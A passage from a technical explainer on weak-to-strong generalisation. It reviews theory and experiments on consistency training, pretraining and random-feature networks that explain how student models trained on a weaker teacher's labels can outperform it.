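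Fine-tuning complicates this because it updates all the weights. A pretrained network and a randomly initialised one with the same architecture can represent exactly the same functions, so the theorems of Lang and colleagues do not distinguish them. The two networks differ in which functions they reach through training. This matters in practice because, as Moniri and Hassani (2025) point out in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues obtained much larger gains by updating the features than by training only a linear head, even though the linear-head student has fewer possible mistake sets.

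Robustness can come from pretraining, which may place paraphrases so close together that a probe with a large enough margin gives them the same label. Without pretraining, one can penalise the student during training for giving neighbours different answers, or use regularisation or early stopping to keep it from fitting every irregularity in the teacher's labels.

### Consistency training on images

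Wei and colleagues tested the penalty in domain adaptation, where a teacher trained on one kind of image labels images of another kind. In one task, the teacher learns from handwritten digits (MNIST) and labels handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M). The other tasks use house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB), synthetic digits and signs, and photographs of animals and vehicles (STL-10 and CIFAR-10).

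The students almost certainly start from random weights, although Wei and colleagues do not say so outright. They train a new classifier on the pseudolabels, using the architecture from *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018). That paper specifies small convolutional networks and their training settings but mentions no pretrained weights.

The penalty is called virtual adversarial training. For each image, the algorithm uses one gradient step to estimate the small pixel change that most alters the student's prediction. It scales this change to a Euclidean length of 1, which is about 0.018 per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a small colour image. The training loss then penalises the student for changing its prediction. The neighbourhood is therefore a small ball around each image, without crops or colour shifts.

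The table shows accuracy in percent on the new kind of image.

| Task | Teacher | Student, pseudolabels only | With consistency penalty | With hidden layers perturbed too | With some pseudolabels ignored too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 93.8 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
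| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 |

On MNIST-M, the penalty nearly halved the student's error, from 39.3% to 20.2%. On CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.3 points, which could be chance because most of the figures come from single runs. *A DIRT-T Approach* describes MNIST as having easily identifiable clusters, and the move from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 as having a more complex structure with less obvious clusters. Tiny pixel changes may therefore do little to connect different photographs of cats. Crops and colour shifts might do more, but this experiment did not include them.

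The last column reflects a weakness of the penalty. When the student disagrees with a pseudolabel, the training loss discourages it from being confident, so a small change to the image can still flip its answer. Robustness is therefore weakest on the pseudolabel errors that the student should correct. Wei and colleagues let the student ignore a growing share of the worst-fitting pseudolabels and trained it to be confident on those images instead. Accuracy on MNIST-M rose by another 12.4 points.

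Another experiment used no pseudolabels. The network was trained to fit the true labels of the original images and to make confident, consistent predictions on the new ones. It reached 67.6% on CIFAR-10, better than every version with pseudolabels, but did worse than the teacher on the other five tasks, with only 28.9% on MNIST-M. A network trained this way can therefore group images consistently but wrongly.

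These results support consistency training more than they support the theorem. In three of the six tasks, the teacher is wrong on more than a third of the images, which exceeds the theorem's limit. One of these is MNIST-M, where the penalty helped most. The students also improved on their teachers without any penalty. Wei and colleagues tuned the learning rate on labelled validation images and reported the best accuracy during training, so they used true labels to choose when to stop. Early stopping may explain part of those gains.

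A network can also be robust by construction, whatever its weights. *A DIRT-T Approach* optionally normalises each colour channel of an image by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With this step, the classifier gives the same answer when a channel becomes uniformly brighter or gains contrast.

### Is there an equivalent for text?

Words cannot change by a small amount, so the version of virtual adversarial training that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow proposed for text in 2016 shifts the vectors that represent them. But a slightly shifted vector usually corresponds to no actual word, so the method does not connect a review to its paraphrases.

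Back-translation matches the paraphrase neighbourhood more closely. Xie and colleagues' error rate of 4.2% on film reviews came from a pretrained model, but they also trained a transformer from random weights with the same 20 labelled reviews. A penalty for inconsistent predictions on back-translations lowered the transformer's error from about 43% to about 25%, and lowered a standard pretrained BERT model's error from about 18% to about 5%. Consistency training therefore helps text students trained from scratch, but in this test it was a poor substitute for pretraining.

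Such a student still depends indirectly on pretraining, because the translation system supplies the knowledge of which texts mean the same thing. It was also trained on true labels. Training the same transformer on the keyword teacher's labels, with and without a paraphrase penalty, would test the expansion theory more directly.

### How close pretraining has to bring the student

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that pretraining is essential because it determines where training starts. They use a *single-index model*, in which the label depends on one direction in the data:

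y = f(v\* · x)

Here x is a Gaussian vector with d entries, v\* is the true direction, and f is a known curve. The teacher uses the same curve with a somewhat wrong direction. The student starts from a direction w and adjusts it by gradient descent, using each example once. All directions have length 1, so w · v\* measures how well the student's direction matches the true one.

The theory concerns curves with no linear or quadratic trend, such as f(z) = z³ − 3z. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with v\*. For a cubic curve, the average pull towards v\* is proportional to the square of this correlation, which is about 0.0001. The number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension d, and the step size is proportional to 1/d, so the total pull adds only about 0.0001 to the correlation, up to a constant. This is negligible next to the initial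 0.01.

The student therefore stays almost at right angles to v\*, even when trained on true labels. Yao and colleagues adapt this result from Jones-McCormick and colleagues. The teacher's direction has a fixed positive correlation with v\*, so in high dimensions the teacher outperforms any randomly initialised student.

Pretraining enters as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is clear enough and close enough to v\*, the student starts inside a region where w · v\* is at least some threshold τ. There, the gradient of the loss on the teacher's labels satisfies

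⟨gradient, w − v\*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v\*‖² − φ‖w − v\*‖.

The left side is positive when a small gradient step moves the student closer to v\*. The constant μ measures the curvature of the loss, and φ bounds how far the teacher's errors can distort the gradient. The left side is certain to be positive as long as the student's distance from v\* is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the teacher's errors.

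For three example curves, the provable region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from v\*, a correlation of more than 0.99. In simulations, the useful region extended to about 50 degrees, a correlation of about 0.64. A random start in 10,000 dimensions is more than 89 degrees from v\*.

The theorem guarantees only that the student stays in the region. A teacher outside the region is further from v\* than the student, but the pretrained student was already closer before it saw any pseudolabels, and it needed them only to choose between the PCA direction and its opposite. If the teacher is inside the region, φ/μ is at least the teacher's distance from v\*, so the bound cannot show that the student improves on the teacher. This resembles the case where a neighbourhood contains a whole class, so that robustness already solves most of the task.

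The simulations are better evidence that the teacher's labels help. With a suitable learning rate, a student that started further from v\* than its teacher ended up closer to v\* than the teacher. Students with good starts also reached a lower error than the teacher, then slowly drifted back towards the teacher's error. Simple geometry can explain both results. If the student and teacher start equally far from v\* in perpendicular directions, the midpoint between them is about 30% closer to v\* than either of them. A student moving in a straight line towards the teacher passes through that midpoint, but reaches the teacher if training continues to the end.

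### Hundreds of pretraining checkpoints

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models at many stages of pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, and smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B as teachers. One task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer for helpfulness, and the other was to predict which answer is more harmless. Each student was a linear head on a frozen checkpoint, trained for one pass over 4,000 examples labelled by the teacher.

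Accuracy was poor at the earliest checkpoints, then rose and levelled off with some fluctuation. For Pythia, it stayed poor for roughly the first 15 checkpoints. These cover only about the first 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, or less than 3%, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very frequently at the start. By this measure, a student needs some pretraining but not nearly all of it.

A linear head on embeddings of the same size has the same capacity at every checkpoint, so the number of mistake sets cannot explain the improvement. The embeddings must have changed in a way that let the head divide the data better.

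Results from probes trained on true labels support the same conclusion. The table shows how much of the variation in the students' accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints each measure explains.

| Model and task | Accuracy of a probe with true labels | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 66% | 37% |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 90% | 26% |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 44% | 45% |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 56% | 35% |

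Yao and colleagues conclude that the probe is substantially more predictive than the loss, which holds in three of the four cases. The correlation is not very surprising, though, because the probe and the student are both linear classifiers for the same task on the same checkpoint. If better embeddings help a classifier trained on true labels, they will probably also help one trained on mostly correct labels. This does not show that the student corrects a larger share of the teacher's errors.

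It would help to measure good-to-bad expansion and robustness at each checkpoint, with the paraphrases and the teacher fixed, to see whether they rise before the student overtakes its teacher. Yao and colleagues measure neither. They suggest that Lang and colleagues' robustness conditions depend on sufficient pretraining, but the digit experiments indicate that consistency training can also provide robustness.

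The impossibility result is also narrow, applying only to curves without a linear or quadratic trend and to a number of examples proportional to the dimension d. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath showed in 2021 that online gradient descent can learn a cubic curve of this kind from a random start with roughly d² examples, or about 100 million for d = 10,000. The language-model tests cover only preference data, and PCA is a very simple stand-in for pretraining. Yao and colleagues accept that students can improve on their teachers without pretraining in some theoretical settings, and limit their claim of necessity to large language models.

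### Gains without pretraining

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, prove such gains for two-layer networks in which the student differs from the teacher only in having many more units. Training adjusts only the second layer, while the first keeps its random initial weights. This makes training a convex problem, so the student cannot get stuck because of a random start, unlike in the single-index model.

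The student improves because gradient descent learns some patterns much faster than others. After time t, the student has fitted a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the teacher's labels in a direction with learning speed λ. Suppose the true pattern has speed 1 and most of the teacher's error has speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the pattern but 4.9% of that error. At t = 500, it has learned 99.3% of that error too, so training must stop early.

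Medvedev and colleagues also show that the student's error can at best be about the square of the teacher's. A short calculation makes this plausible. Scale the true function f to have a mean square of 1, and let L be the squared error of a teacher that fits f as well as its features allow. Its predictions then consist of (1 − L)f plus an unrelated part with mean square L(1 − L). The teacher's error therefore has two parts:

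L² + L(1 − L) = L

The first part of the teacher's error, L², comes from predicting too small a multiple of f. The second comes from the component of the teacher's predictions that is unrelated to f, which early stopping can remove. If it removes all of that component, the student still copies the teacher's too-small multiple of f, so its error is L². If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's is 0.01.

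*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that students can reach this limit with the common ReLU activation and a target of a single degree of complexity. The gain can be smaller or absent with other stopping times or with targets that mix several degrees. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that the student's test error can even have a better scaling law than the teacher's.

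Moniri and Hassani show that a student can outperform its teacher through regularisation alone. Both are linear models trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. A teacher whose penalty is too small fits noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove some of that noise. The student can never outperform the teacher if the teacher's penalty is optimal or too large.

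Suppose both models have four examples per dimension and the noise is as strong as the signal. Their formulas then give a teacher without a penalty an error of 0.33 beyond the unavoidable noise, on a scale where 1 means having learned nothing. A student with a penalty of 0.25 reduces this to 0.26. The teacher would have had an error of 0.24 with the same penalty, so the student only partly makes up for the teacher's poor training.

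None of these proofs uses neighbours or expansion. They concern regression, not classification, and the student improves on the teacher by removing the parts of the teacher's error that it learns slowly or penalises. However, the patterns that random-feature networks learn first tend to vary smoothly, so an early-stopped student often gives nearby inputs similar outputs. That could make it robust on small balls around images, but it would not make it robust on paraphrases, whose words may have little in common.

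In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025), the student can represent the teacher exactly and fits every pseudolabel, so it corrects none of the teacher's errors on the training examples. The teacher is barely better than random guessing, yet with enough pseudolabels the student becomes almost perfectly accurate on new examples. The student succeeds because its features give more weight than the teacher's to the direction that determines the true labels. Many pseudolabels then reinforce that direction, while their errors spread over a huge number of unimportant directions.

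This result shows that a student can beat its teacher without disagreeing with it on the training data, which the counting argument cannot explain. However, Wu and Sahai treat the Gaussian features as idealised pretrained ones, so the result is not about students without pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* covers a two-layer convolutional student that learns its own features from the labels of a linear convolutional teacher. Yao and colleagues list this paper among the results that do not need pretraining and attribute the student's gains to benign overfitting, in which fitting the wrong labels does little harm on new examples.

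### What the student has learned and the teacher has not

Pretraining can also help without making neighbours more alike. In Moniri and Hassani's summary, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proposes that the outcome depends on the overlap between the features that the teacher has not learned and those that the student learned in pretraining. In the review example, the teacher has no feature for the overall opinion of a sentence, but SentenceBERT probably has one.

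Moniri and Hassani model this by letting the student penalise one direction less than the others. The closer that direction is to the true one, the larger the benefit. In the example with an optimally regularised teacher, a direction with a correlation of 0.98 lowers the error from 0.24 to about 0.17 at a penalty of 0.25. With a perfect correlation and a very large penalty on all other directions, the error approaches 0.056, the square of the teacher's error of 0.236. This is the same limit as in random-feature networks, because the student again copies too small a multiple of the truth.

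They also study a task with an easy part and a hard part, such as holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Grammar and vocabulary are easy but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard but useful in many tasks. The teacher learns only the easy part. The pretrained student already has the hard part and can learn the easy part from the teacher in a single gradient step, but too much training on the teacher's labels could make it forget the hard part.

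*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves something similar for a student with features for several tasks. The student learns the target task from the teacher while keeping its features for the others. The paper also suggests why Burns and colleagues got better results when they first trained the student on task-related text without labels. This training may focus the student on inputs from the relevant task and so align it more closely with that task.

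These theories and the expansion theory agree that good embeddings help, but they lead to different measurements. Xue and colleagues' theory compares the two models' features and does not need a neighbourhood. A student might do well on one measure and badly on the other, so it would be useful to check both on the same task.

### Pretrained students on images

Burns and colleagues included an early image test in their 2023 paper. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were linear probes on two networks pretrained with DINO, a method for learning from images without labels. All figures are ImageNet accuracy.

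| Student | Teacher | Student with teacher's labels | Student with true labels | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Vision transformer | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The stronger student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap. AlexNet was wrong on 43.4% of the images, so the theorem of Wei and colleagues cannot explain either gain. The theorems of Lang and colleagues allow higher error rates but require the teacher to be right more often than wrong in every class. AlexNet's accuracy averages 56.6% across 1,000 classes, so it very probably fails to meet that condition in some of them.

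Expansion is still a plausible explanation for many classes. DINO trains a network to give similar outputs to different crops of the same image, so it directly encourages robustness on a neighbourhood of crops. If AlexNet misclassifies a dog in one crop but recognises it in another, the second crop is a good neighbour, and a probe on DINO embeddings would probably give both the same label. Guo and colleagues extended weak-to-strong experiments to other vision foundation models in 2024.

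These tests do not separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. One could separate them by training the same vision transformer from random weights on AlexNet's labels, with and without consistency training on crops. If consistency training closed most of the gap to the pretrained student, robustness would be the likely reason pretraining helps; otherwise, the features themselves would probably matter more.
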